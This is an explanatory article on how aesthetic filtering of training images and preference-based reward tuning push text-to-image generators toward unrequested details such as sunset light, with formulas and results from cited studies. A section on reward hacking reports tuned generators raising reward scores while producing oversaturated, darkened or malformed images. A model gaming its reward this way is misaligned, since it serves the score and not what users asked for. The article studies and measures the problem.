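*As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) supports the complaint. In the experiment, nearly 1,900 people had ten attempts to reproduce a target picture using DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, or DALL·E 3 with automatic rewriting. People whose prompts were rewritten ended up further from the target than those who used DALL·E 3 without rewriting. The task favoured control over the image, because everyone had an exact picture to match and any invented detail was likely to be wrong. The experiment didn't measure how people feel about the extra detail when they have only a vague idea of what they want, which is probably more common.

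Letting users see the rewritten prompt would address much of the objection to rewriting. Google Cloud's web console has a button that expands a prompt and shows the result in a box, where users can edit it before generating an image. A user who wanted ordinary afternoon light could delete "golden hour" and keep the rest.

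## Choosing training images by a beauty score

Many developers choose training images partly by the beauty scores of an aesthetic predictor, which could make evening light more common even if no caption mentioned it. If this causes an unwanted sunset, there is no text to check, whereas a sunset caused by a prompt rewriter can often be traced to the words "golden hour" in the rewritten prompt.

The best-documented beauty-score predictor comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models.

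### How the LAION predictor works

As Schuhmann (2022) explains in *LAION-Aesthetics*, the predictor estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" OpenAI's CLIP model first turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. The predictor multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, the score is

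$$s(x) = a \cdot f(x) + b,$$

where training sets the weights $a$ and the constant $b$.

The formula doesn't use the caption or prompt, so a flat grey photograph gets the same low score whether someone wanted "a beach" or "a dull beach in February". Because the score is a simple sum, any part of the embedding that goes with a low sun would add about as many points to a picture of a car park as to one of a beach.

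CLIP represents text in the same way as images, so a search can be steered toward beautiful images. LAION built a demonstration that adds an "aesthetic embedding" to the user's query before looking for matching images.

Schuhmann also tried more complicated predictors. Some of them matched people's ratings slightly better, but he kept the simple one because its rankings looked best to him. He then used it to sort 2.37 billion web images with English captions:

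| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Most of the first versions of Stable Diffusion used the cut-off of 5. According to Hugging Face's model card *Stable Diffusion*, version 1.1 was trained without a beauty filter. Version 1.2 continued from there for 515,000 steps on images that scored above 5, and versions 1.3 and 1.4 continued from version 1.2 with the same cut-off.

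### How a filter changes a default

In the invented collection from earlier, 600 of the 2,500 images captioned "beach" (24%) show a sunset. Suppose 30% of the sunset images pass the beauty threshold but only 10% of the others do. That leaves 180 sunset images and 190 others, so sunsets now make up 49% of the beach images, although no caption has changed and nobody set out to collect sunsets.

The general rule is

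$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{pass rate of sunsets}}{\text{pass rate of other images}}.$$

Here the filter triples the odds of a sunset. If the same pass rates hold for every subject, it triples them at every guidance strength. Under ideal guidance, the share of sunsets would rise from 65% to 85% at strength 2, and from 92% to 97% at strength 3.

A filter would also affect subjects that have no special connection with sunsets. If 1% of car park pictures showed a sunset before filtering, about 3% would afterwards. An association with the word "beach" wouldn't cause that increase, so counting sunsets over car parks is one way to tell the two causes apart.

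Stricter thresholds usually have a larger effect. Suppose the scores of ordinary beach pictures average 5.0 and those of sunsets average 5.4, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 (invented numbers again):

| Minimum score | Beach images left, of 2,500 | Sunset share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 24% |
| 5 | 1,423 | 33% |
| 6 | 112 | 61% |
| 6.5 | 11 | 76% |

A difference of 0.4 points matters little for a typical image but a great deal among the few with very high scores. The images developers keep for the last, most selective stage of training could therefore be much more uniform than the ones they started with.

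### What gets a high score

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues audited the LAION predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). They studied the 1.2 billion web images that had scored at least 4.5, and ran the predictor on 249,351 artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. They mostly compared images scoring above and below 6.5, a common cut-off for "high quality" in research.

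The clearest results come from WikiArt, which sorts its pictures by genre. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes are 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored 6.5 or more:

| Genre | Images | Scored 6.5 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 539 | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 693 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 505 | 3.8% |
| Illustration | 1,902 | 11 | 0.6% |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 3 | 0.2% |
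| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 0 | 0% |

Cityscapes may lead because of two French painters. Edouard Cortès has 208 of his 214 pictures above the line, and Antoine Blanchard has 168 of his 170. If WikiArt lists all of these as cityscapes, the rate for other painters' cityscapes is about 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes. Cortès is known for painting Paris streets in the evening and in the rain, and his scores could equally reflect the light, the busy streets or his style. Picasso has one picture above the line out of 762, and Salvador Dalí has none out of 479.

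Only 177 images from the Metropolitan Museum scored 6.5 or higher. They include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The Japanese printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of them. None of the 177 came from the departments of Egyptian, Islamic, or Greek and Roman art, or from the department that covers Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in this, though they grant that the predictor may simply give low scores to three-dimensional objects. That probably explains a good part of the gap, because only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5.

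For the web images, the researchers checked whether captions with certain words were more common above 6.5 than chance would predict. Their measure is

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{word and high score})}{P(\text{word})\,P(\text{high score})},$$

which is above zero when a word and a high score go together. Of the words they tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest value, while words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to be included than captions mentioning Jews or Muslims. The source of the images changed too. In the large collection, the most common websites were mainly online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. Above 6.5, more of them were sites where independent artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px.

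The predictor doesn't take captions as input, so the result for women must come from something in the pictures. Portraits score well, and captions of portraits may mention women more often than men. Taylor and colleagues connect the result to the "male gaze" of Western art, but the very low rate for nude paintings doesn't fit that explanation well. Some word counts are also ambiguous. The identity terms include "white", but many of the 9,617 high-scoring captions with that word could describe a dress or a wall.

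The beauty score seems to measure how recognizable and scenic an image is. Taylor and colleagues would describe it as a measure of photorealism, but in their own figures Impressionist paintings reach 6.5 nearly as often as Realist ones (4.9% against 5.9%), and the museum's European paintings reach it more often than its photographs (1.5% against 0.2%).

### Where the scores came from

The predictor learned from three collections of rated images, which Taylor and colleagues traced through web pages, code and an unlisted YouTube video:

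| Collection | Images | Who gave the scores | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 photographs | Users of the contest site dpchallenge.com | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

About 60% of the images are therefore contest photographs from 2002 to 2012. In the second collection, the 50 most active people gave 87.4% of the ratings, and its documentation includes a warning that their taste will lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Most images in the second and third collections have a rating from only one person. Schuhmann decided how to combine the three collections based on what looked best to him.

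The contest scores can also rank photographs only within a theme. On dpchallenge.com, people vote on how good a photograph is for a set theme, such as skyscapes, and the highest average wins. If a skyscape scores higher than a photograph from a contest about fear, that doesn't show it is the better photograph. The paper that introduced AVA reports that contests with unpleasant themes get lower scores overall.

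Suppose two photographs each beat 90% of the entries in their own contests, but the one in the sunset contest averages 6.8 and the one in the fear contest averages 6.0 (invented scores). Both met their contest's brief equally well, but the predictor is trained only on the two scores, so it learns that whatever sets sunsets apart from frightening scenes is worth 0.8 points. Subtracting each contest's average before training would be a simple way to stop the theme itself from counting as beauty, though it would lose some information if certain themes really do attract better photographs.

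Averaging the votes also hides disagreement. The AVA researchers found that the photographs people disagreed about most tended to be unconventional. If half the voters give a strange picture 9 and the other half give it 3, its average is 6, the same as a pleasant picture that everyone gives 6. A cut-off of 6.5 excludes both, even though half the voters loved the strange one.

### From the score to the pictures

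The audit shows which images get high scores, but it doesn't show that a generator trained on them adds anything to its pictures. It also mostly compares different subjects, which is less relevant to additions than comparing pictures of the same subject. If landscapes pass the filter more often than shoes, the model trains on more landscapes, but what it learns to draw for "a beach" depends on which beach pictures pass.

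Taylor and colleagues sorted the art by genre, style and artist, and searched the captions for words about identity, so they report no score for sunsets. LAION's data lists a caption and a score for each image, so it would be fairly easy to compare the scores of images whose captions mention both "beach" and "sunset" with those whose captions mention only "beach". Captions for many sunset images don't mention the sunset, so a program that recognizes evening light would give a better answer.

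Several experiments have compared training with and without filtering, but they didn't measure how often the models add things nobody asked for. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports training the Stable Diffusion 2 design once on about a billion images and once on a cleaned quarter of them. Cleaning raised the average beauty score of the training images from 5.00 to 5.33, and the score of the generated pictures rose from 5.07 to 5.20. The selection therefore affects the output to some extent, though the cleaning also removed duplicates, so beauty wasn't the only thing that changed. Scores on TIFA stayed about the same, but TIFA checks only for requested things, so it would miss additions.

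In *LACON*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on between 5% and 100% of a collection of 110 million images, which they filtered by setting minimum levels for beauty, sharpness and other qualities together. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions, the model scored 67.0 with no filter, 68.0 when the filter kept 65% of the images, and 58.3 with the strictest filter. Filtering therefore helped slightly at best, and severe filtering did harm, but these scores don't measure what the model added.

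Their own method is more useful for this question. It keeps every image and gives the model the image's quality scores along with the caption, so that a user can later ask for a high or a low beauty score. In simplified form, the program can then apply guidance towards beauty separately from guidance towards the prompt:

$$\hat v = v(\varnothing) + w\,\big(v(c) - v(\varnothing)\big) + w_a\,\big(v(c, \text{high score}) - v(c)\big)$$

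The last term is the difference that a high beauty score makes when the prompt stays the same. It nearly isolates the aesthetic prior, the part of a model's prior that comes from selecting or rewarding attractive pictures. Someone could type "a beach", change the requested score from 3 to 7, and count the sunsets and boats at each score. Liang and colleagues publish sample pictures at scores of 3, 5 and 7, but for long prompts that leave little unspecified. One prompt already asks for a café bathed in "a golden glow".

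A rougher test would be to compare Stable Diffusion 1.1, which came before the beauty filter, with version 1.2, which came after it. Version 1.2 also had more training, and its filter removed images with likely watermarks, so a difference between the two wouldn't prove that beauty was the cause. It would be best to run both without guidance, because guidance relies on training without prompts, which the model card mentions only from version 1.3. If version 1.2 added sunsets to beaches and car parks no more often than version 1.1, that would be a reason to doubt that a cut-off of 5 has much effect.

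An experiment on a safety filter shows how to test the effect of filtering training images. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) compared models trained with and without a filter meant to remove images of children. The models had the same starting weights, saw their data in the same order, and were given the same prompts and seeds. On one dataset, the models trained with the filter drew older people when the prompt asked for a woman or a mother. The prompt hadn't specified an age, so the filter had changed a detail the model had to fill in. A beauty filter could change the light over a beach in the same way, but nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment.

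### Fine-tuning on a few thousand images

Selection is strictest at the fine-tuning stage. *Alchemist* (Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Emu, a model Meta described in 2023. Meta's work on Emu showed that further training on a small, carefully chosen set of images could substantially improve both how the pictures looked and how well they followed instructions. Similar fine-tuning stages then became standard.

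To build a public dataset of this kind, Startsev and colleagues reduced about 10 billion web images to 3,350. For the last step, they scored a thousand images by hand and looked for signals inside an existing image generator that separated the better ones from the worse. They wanted attractive, fairly complex images and excluded minimalist ones, so a photograph of empty sand under a plain sky would probably have been left out.

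A set this small could strongly influence a model's defaults, because the model trains on the same images repeatedly. Based on the published training settings, the oldest model trained on each image about 120 times, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did so more than 900 times. If the set contained ten beaches and eight had a low sun, those eight pictures could strongly affect how the model draws a beach by default.

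The researchers fine-tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion and had three trained raters compare pictures for 500 prompts. The raters judged the fine-tuned model's picture more complex (richer in detail and content) in 67% to 81% of comparisons with the original model. Some of the prompts were as short as "a white towel" and "a yellow wall", so much of the extra detail was probably unrequested. This is the best evidence here that the choice of training images can make a model add things nobody asked for.

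The Alchemist experiment is weaker evidence about beauty scores, because the researchers also selected images for complexity. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on 3,350 images with LAION beauty scores of at least 6.5. The Alchemist models beat these control models on complexity 72% to 78% of the time, about as often as they beat the original models. If a high beauty score alone made scenes much more complex, the Alchemist models should have beaten the controls less often. But the raters didn't compare the control models directly with the originals, and complexity ratings can miss changes such as a sunset replacing a midday sky.

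The raters also answered a question about the effect of extra objects when judging how well each picture matched its prompt. Startsev and colleagues report only the overall verdict, which mostly showed no significant difference. The answers to that question would be worth publishing because they deal directly with additions.

In another comparison, the researchers selected the same number of images by applying strict thresholds to existing predictors of beauty, technical quality and complexity. Models fine-tuned on that set followed prompts much worse than the Alchemist models, losing to them on this measure in 78% to 94% of comparisons. The researchers partly attributed this to "content bias", meaning that the strict thresholds had selected too narrow a range of subjects. They had seen a similar problem earlier in their selection, when they chose an image quality threshold that would avoid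 filling the set with architecture and interiors. These results don't show whether the pictures gained unwanted things or lost requested ones, but they suggest that a strict quality score also selects for content.

### Filtering in recent models

Developers still use beauty scores, including LAION's. *FlowTok* (2025) describes a model trained first on images with LAION scores above 5 and then fine-tuned on those above 6. In *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the beauty score removed more images than any step except the initial size check. The low-scoring images had a lot of text and little colour, while the high-scoring ones looked like professional photographs and paintings. According to Liang and colleagues, Tencent discarded more than 55% of the raw images for HunyuanImage 3.0 and applied the same quality thresholds to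 every type of content. A single threshold favours scenic subjects if the score it uses resembles LAION's.

Some developers try to limit the side effects. *LTX-Video* (2025) describes a video generator whose developers trained their own predictor on tens of thousands of pairs of images, in which people had marked the more attractive one. The paper reports that this approach reduced the shift in content that filtering by beauty can cause, but the developers still fine-tuned the model on the most attractive material. Even Lee and colleagues at Krea, who criticize beauty scores, fine-tune on a small set chosen by hand.

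Filters unrelated to taste can also narrow what a model draws. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares training with and without an extra filter whose criteria include brightness and image shape. With the filter, the score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12, and the developers dropped the filter.

Outsiders can't tell how much beauty counted in choosing the training images for many commercial models. Taylor and colleagues note that the model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data, without naming the filters. The smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rarely drew sunset light in the test by Li and colleagues, so if a beauty filter was part of its training, the filter did not make the model add sunset light routinely.

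## Training on human votes

When two pictures match the prompt "a beach" equally well, people can choose between them only by details the prompt didn't specify. If one shows a sunset and the other midday light, and most people vote for the sunset, a generator trained on those votes will draw more sunsets. Each vote covers the whole picture, so a voter who likes the light but not a boat in the scene can't say so.

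A beauty filter can only select from images that already exist. People usually vote on pictures that generators have made, so their votes can reinforce anything a generator happens to draw, including a joke on a road sign.

### How votes become a score

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which links the scores of two pictures to the chance that people prefer one of them. Let $r(x,c)$ be the score, or reward, of picture $x$ for prompt $c$. The predicted probability that a voter prefers picture $x_A$ to picture $x_B$ is

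$$P(x_A \succ x_B \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_A,c) - r(x_B,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores predict an even split, a difference of 1 predicts that 73% of voters prefer the higher-scoring picture, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, give the standard way to learn these scores. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize

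$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)\big],$$

where $x_w$ is the picture that won a vote, $x_l$ is the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all votes. The loss is largest when the model confidently predicts the wrong winner.

Suppose 73% of voters prefer the sunset version of a beach picture to the same picture at midday. The best-fitting scores are then about 1 apart, since $\ln(0.73/0.27)$ is about 1. The reward model gives each picture a single score, so it would learn the same difference whether 73% of people always wanted a sunset or everyone wanted one 73% of the time. A generator should treat these situations differently, because only the first includes users who never want the sunset.

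### How tuning amplifies a majority taste

Developers then tune the image model to produce pictures with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. In its ideal form, the goal is to find the probabilities $p$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the starting model draws picture $x$ for prompt $c$. The KL divergence measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method with this kind of penalty and a limit on the size of each update.

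The best solution has a simple form:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(c)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $p^*$ into the goal, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(c) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the maximum is at $p = p^*$.

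If every sunset picture scores 1 more than every other beach picture, tuning multiplies the odds of a sunset by $e^{1/\beta}$. In the invented collection, 24% of beach pictures show a sunset before tuning:

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Sunset share |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 1 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | Over 99.9% |

At $\beta = 0.25$, only one picture in 20 lacks a sunset, although 27% of voters preferred midday. The formula would give sunsets in 73% of pictures, matching the vote, if $\beta$ were 1 and the starting model drew sunsets half the time. With a smaller $\beta$, the model can end up drawing what the majority prefers almost every time.

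Tuning can make a slightly preferred detail much more common. Suppose 55% of voters prefer a beach with a sailing boat to one without, which gives the boat an edge of 0.2, and the starting model draws a boat in one beach picture out of ten. After ideal tuning, boats would appear in 20% of beach pictures at $\beta = 0.25$ and 86% at $\beta = 0.05$.

Real training stops before it reaches this optimum. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues give a similar penalty a weight of 0.0001 for one generator and 0.001 for another, but they stop after at most 150 rounds. With weights that low, the length of training probably limits the change more than the penalty does. The table therefore shows the direction of the effect, but not the share of sunsets to expect in a particular product.

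### How a small edge gets a full-sized push

A common way to tune the image model is to generate a group of pictures for one prompt, score them, and compare each score with the rest of the group. Picture $i$ gets an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

Training then makes pictures with a positive advantage more probable and pictures with a negative one less probable.

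Wang and colleagues found that the division can exaggerate tiny differences between scores. In an invented example, four beach pictures score 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If the scores are instead 0.300, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.302, the advantages are the same, although the pictures are almost tied. The researchers call this an "illusory advantage". They report that reward models often give very similar scores to pictures of the same prompt, so training can optimize for tiny differences or errors in the scores.

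This matters for forced choices such as the light over a beach. If the top picture in each group usually has a sunset, training pushes towards sunsets about equally hard whether voters love them or barely prefer them. In the ideal formula, dividing the rewards by a small standard deviation is like using a smaller $\beta$.

Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates. A second kind of reward model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. On their own benchmark, UniGenBench, the method improved overall accuracy by 5.84 points, and they report much less deterioration in the pictures. However, the method does not protect against a consistent taste. If the reward model chooses the sunset over midday every time, the sunset pictures win all of those comparisons, even if the real preference is slight.

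### When scores rise and pictures get worse

Reward hacking means raising a reward model's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Sunsets with colours so garish that the voters would reject them would be reward hacking. A rise in sunsets from 24% to 95% needn't be, since most voters in the example prefer each sunset.

When Wang and colleagues trained on each of two reward models, which are meant to predict which picture people would choose, scores kept rising while the pictures got worse. Training on HPSv2 made pictures oversaturated, and training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark. Since the pictures drifted in different directions, the drift probably came from flaws in each reward model rather than from a taste that most people share.

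Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several kinds of reward on the same generator. The team, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, trained Janus-Pro, a small open model, for about 3,000 steps with each of these rewards:

| Reward | What it measures | What happened to the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference, including looks | Striking colours, vivid backgrounds, oversaturation |
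| Grounding DINO | Whether a detector finds the requested objects | Simpler scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | Whether a language model thinks the picture matches the prompt | Simpler scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO together | Both | More balanced scores, but still oversaturated |

With HPS alone, the measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the rewards for matching the prompt raised prompt-matching scores but lowered scores for looks, while training on HPS did the opposite.

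All four setups also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. The researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one malformed picture and one clean one. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, which is about chance, and a separate beauty score favored it in only 42%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. An extra limb looks like a drawing error that the rewards failed to penalize, so it is poor evidence of a taste for extra things, even though nobody asked for it.

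The tuned models did improve on WISE, a separate benchmark. Training on HPS raised the score for looks from 0.38 to 0.61, for realism from 0.36 to 0.45, and for consistency with the prompt from 0.24 to 0.30. When Hong and colleagues added a reward that penalized malformed objects, realism rose further to 0.58 and looks fell to 0.55. So some of the earlier gain in looks may have come from making images less realistic than they could have been.

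### Style is better documented than added objects

Kao and colleagues observe that reward models often put too much weight on bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. They don't measure how often this happens, but they did tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, and test how well it could draw in a requested style. On UniGenBench++, an extension of Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the style score fell from 87.6 to 81.2 for short prompts and from 91.7 to 82.7 for long ones. Training on PickScore also lowered the style score, but by less. On another benchmark, TIIF, the model tuned on HPSv3 improved on style with short prompts and got worse with long ones.

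Their alternative is to learn a list of written rules from 256 pairs of pictures that people had compared, then have a vision-language model score each picture against the rules. When they trained on rules learned from HPSv3's data, the style scores on UniGenBench++ stayed near 90. This suggests that the way HPSv3 turns votes into a single score caused at least some of the damage, since votes from the same source did less harm when turned into written rules.

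Kao and colleagues give one example of an added object. The prompt was for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator also drew a person, and HPSv3 gave the picture a high score. Chef's hats are associated with chefs, so the generator might sometimes have drawn a person even before this training. We would expect this result if reward models favour pictures of people, but one picture can't show how much the training contributed.

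Ban and colleagues give two more examples. Their tuned model put unrequested, garbled lettering on a napkin. It also turned a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's author, into something closer to a photograph. They found both tendencies repeatedly among the 205 failures they examined, but they don't say how many failures were of each kind. The napkin shows that training on votes can encourage unrequested writing, so votes may also be the source of the joke on the road sign, though that lettering was legible.

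The evidence for changes of style is therefore stronger than the evidence for added objects, which is a handful of pictures. Several groups found shifts in colour, light or realism with different reward models, and some measured them. A sunset is a matter of light and colour, so these studies better support the idea that votes could produce a sunset than that they could produce a boat.

### Asking for unattractive pictures

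If training on votes has given a generator a strong taste, that taste should show most clearly when a user asks for the opposite. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* with prompts for deliberately unattractive pictures. They took 300 random captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each caption, they drew two to four of the 12 qualities covered by a guide for human raters, such as lighting, colour and detail. The language model Qwen3-VL then rewrote the caption to ask for what the guide describes as bad versions of those qualities, such as blur, gloomy light or a disordered composition.

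Ten generators drew a picture for each original caption and for each rewritten prompt. The researchers scored both pictures with HPSv3, but in each case they gave it only the original caption, so that the score would mostly reflect conventional attractiveness. The score of a generator that did as it was told should therefore fall a long way. This table gives the average scores, with those for the original captions worked out from the published differences:

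| Generator | Original caption | Unattractive prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| PrefFlux | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| FLUX Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
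| Playground v2.5 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1 dev tuned for preference, had the smallest drop. Its pictures for the unattractive prompts scored higher than FLUX.1 dev's pictures for ordinary captions. Qwen3-VL also judged which picture in each pair better fitted the unattractive prompt. In about 64% of DanceFlux's pairs, it rated the picture made from that prompt as no better a fit than the one made from the ordinary caption.

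The most informative comparison is between three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: the original and two tuned versions from the same earlier work. One was tuned on GenEval, which checks for requested objects, colours and positions, and the other on PickScore, which predicts people's preferences. Tuning on GenEval left the drop almost unchanged, while tuning on PickScore nearly halved it. Further training alone therefore doesn't make a generator resist unattractive prompts, and the choice of reward seems to matter.

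HPSv3 is an imperfect measure here because it may share quirks with the rewards that some of these generators were trained on. But when another model rated the images for the requested qualities, DanceFlux and the PickScore version were also further from what the prompts asked for than their base models. Most of the comparisons between base and tuned models gave p-values below 0.00001.

Tuning for taste doesn't always have this effect. FLUX Krea also went through preference tuning, but it followed the unattractive prompts better than FLUX.1 dev did. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because it started from a rawer version of FLUX, had only light tuning, or learned a more particular taste than the average. Google's Nano Banana followed these prompts best and still produced attractive pictures for ordinary captions, so a generator can have attractive defaults and still give them up when asked.

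### Reward models that favour the prettier picture

The researchers also tested the reward models themselves. They gave each one the unattractive prompt and both pictures, and counted how often it gave the higher score to the picture that Qwen3-VL had judged the better fit:

| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 97% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
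| HPS | 84% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| MPS | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

HPSv3 gave the higher score to the wrong picture in 62% of pairs. In one of these pairs, the prompt asked for a noisy, low-quality image with poor lighting. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that matched the prompt and 11.56 to the pretty one that didn't.

Several of the reward models started from BLIP or CLIP, which only match images with text. BLIP and CLIP themselves did well, so the prompts were not too complicated for models of this kind. But the percentages probably overstate how well most models did. The published scores imply that the unattractive picture was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a program that always chose it would have scored very high. The area under the ROC curve, which accounts for this imbalance and is 0.5 for chance, is still 0.89 for BLIP and 0.39 for HPSv3. Qwen3-VL both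 wrote the prompts and judged the pictures, but its ratings agreed well with people's (κ = 0.80).

HPSv3's training data may explain part of its result. According to Guo and colleagues, its developers accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs where agreement between annotators was above 95%. Unusual tastes show up mainly as disagreement, so this filtering removes most of the votes from which the model could have learned them.

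HPSv3 also scores Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.2, while attractive AI-generated images typically score between 10 and 15. Guo and colleagues found low scores for a collection of about 10,000 real artworks too. These reward models learned mainly from photographs and AI-generated images, so the low scores may be due as much to a shortage of paintings in the training data as to a bias against gloomy images.

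The test on emotions avoids that problem by changing only a face. In their poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Guo and colleagues describe editing the same face to show different emotions, then asking reward models to pick out the negative one. This is how often they were right:

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96% | 79% | 95% |
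| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time when the prompt specified anger. Generators can learn this bias. The poster reports that DanceFlux drew neutral or happy faces when prompted for negative emotions, but gives no rate.

These are failures to follow an explicit request, so they are not strictly additions. But a generator that brightens a picture the user wanted gloomy will probably also brighten one where the user didn't mention the light. Someone could check this by counting the sunsets the same ten generators draw for "a beach".

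### A penalty for unrequested things

If votes encourage additions, developers could add a reward that discourages them. Ban and colleagues tried this in 2026. All of them work at Arena, a company that runs a website where people compare pictures from two unnamed generators. They combined three rewards with equal weight:

- The preference reward is a Bradley–Terry model trained on about 5 million Arena votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators.
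- The faithfulness reward is the share of requested details that appear in the picture. A language model split 10,000 prompts into about 182,000 yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answered them for each picture.
- The constraint reward uses another 26,000 questions to check for things that shouldn't be there, such as scenery behind a logo that was meant to have no background.

The constraint reward applies only to the 3,140 of 10,000 prompts that a language model labelled "strict". For each of these, one question is whether the picture is free of "prominent objects, scenery, or decorative details" that the prompt didn't request. This is much closer to the definition of an addition than the usual checks for missing things. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the language model on whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time.

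The researchers also added checks for garbled text and for drift towards photographs. A picture that fails either check loses any positive preference reward, but passing earns nothing extra. When they instead gave points for passing, the tuned model won 53% of comparisons with the original rather than 63%.

To test the combinations, they tuned FLUX.2 dev with each one and had two language models compare its pictures with those of the original model for 1,000 prompts. This table shows how often the tuned model won:

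| Rewards used in training | Judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, with the constraint on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Both, with the constraint on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with checks for reward hacking | 63.5% | 56.7% |
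| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Five million votes were of little use as the only reward. The model trained on them was about as good as the original with Gemini as the judge and worse with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and it followed prompts less well as training went on. The researchers describe its pictures as drifting towards "generic embellishment" while leaving out requested content. Adding the faithfulness reward helped a lot.

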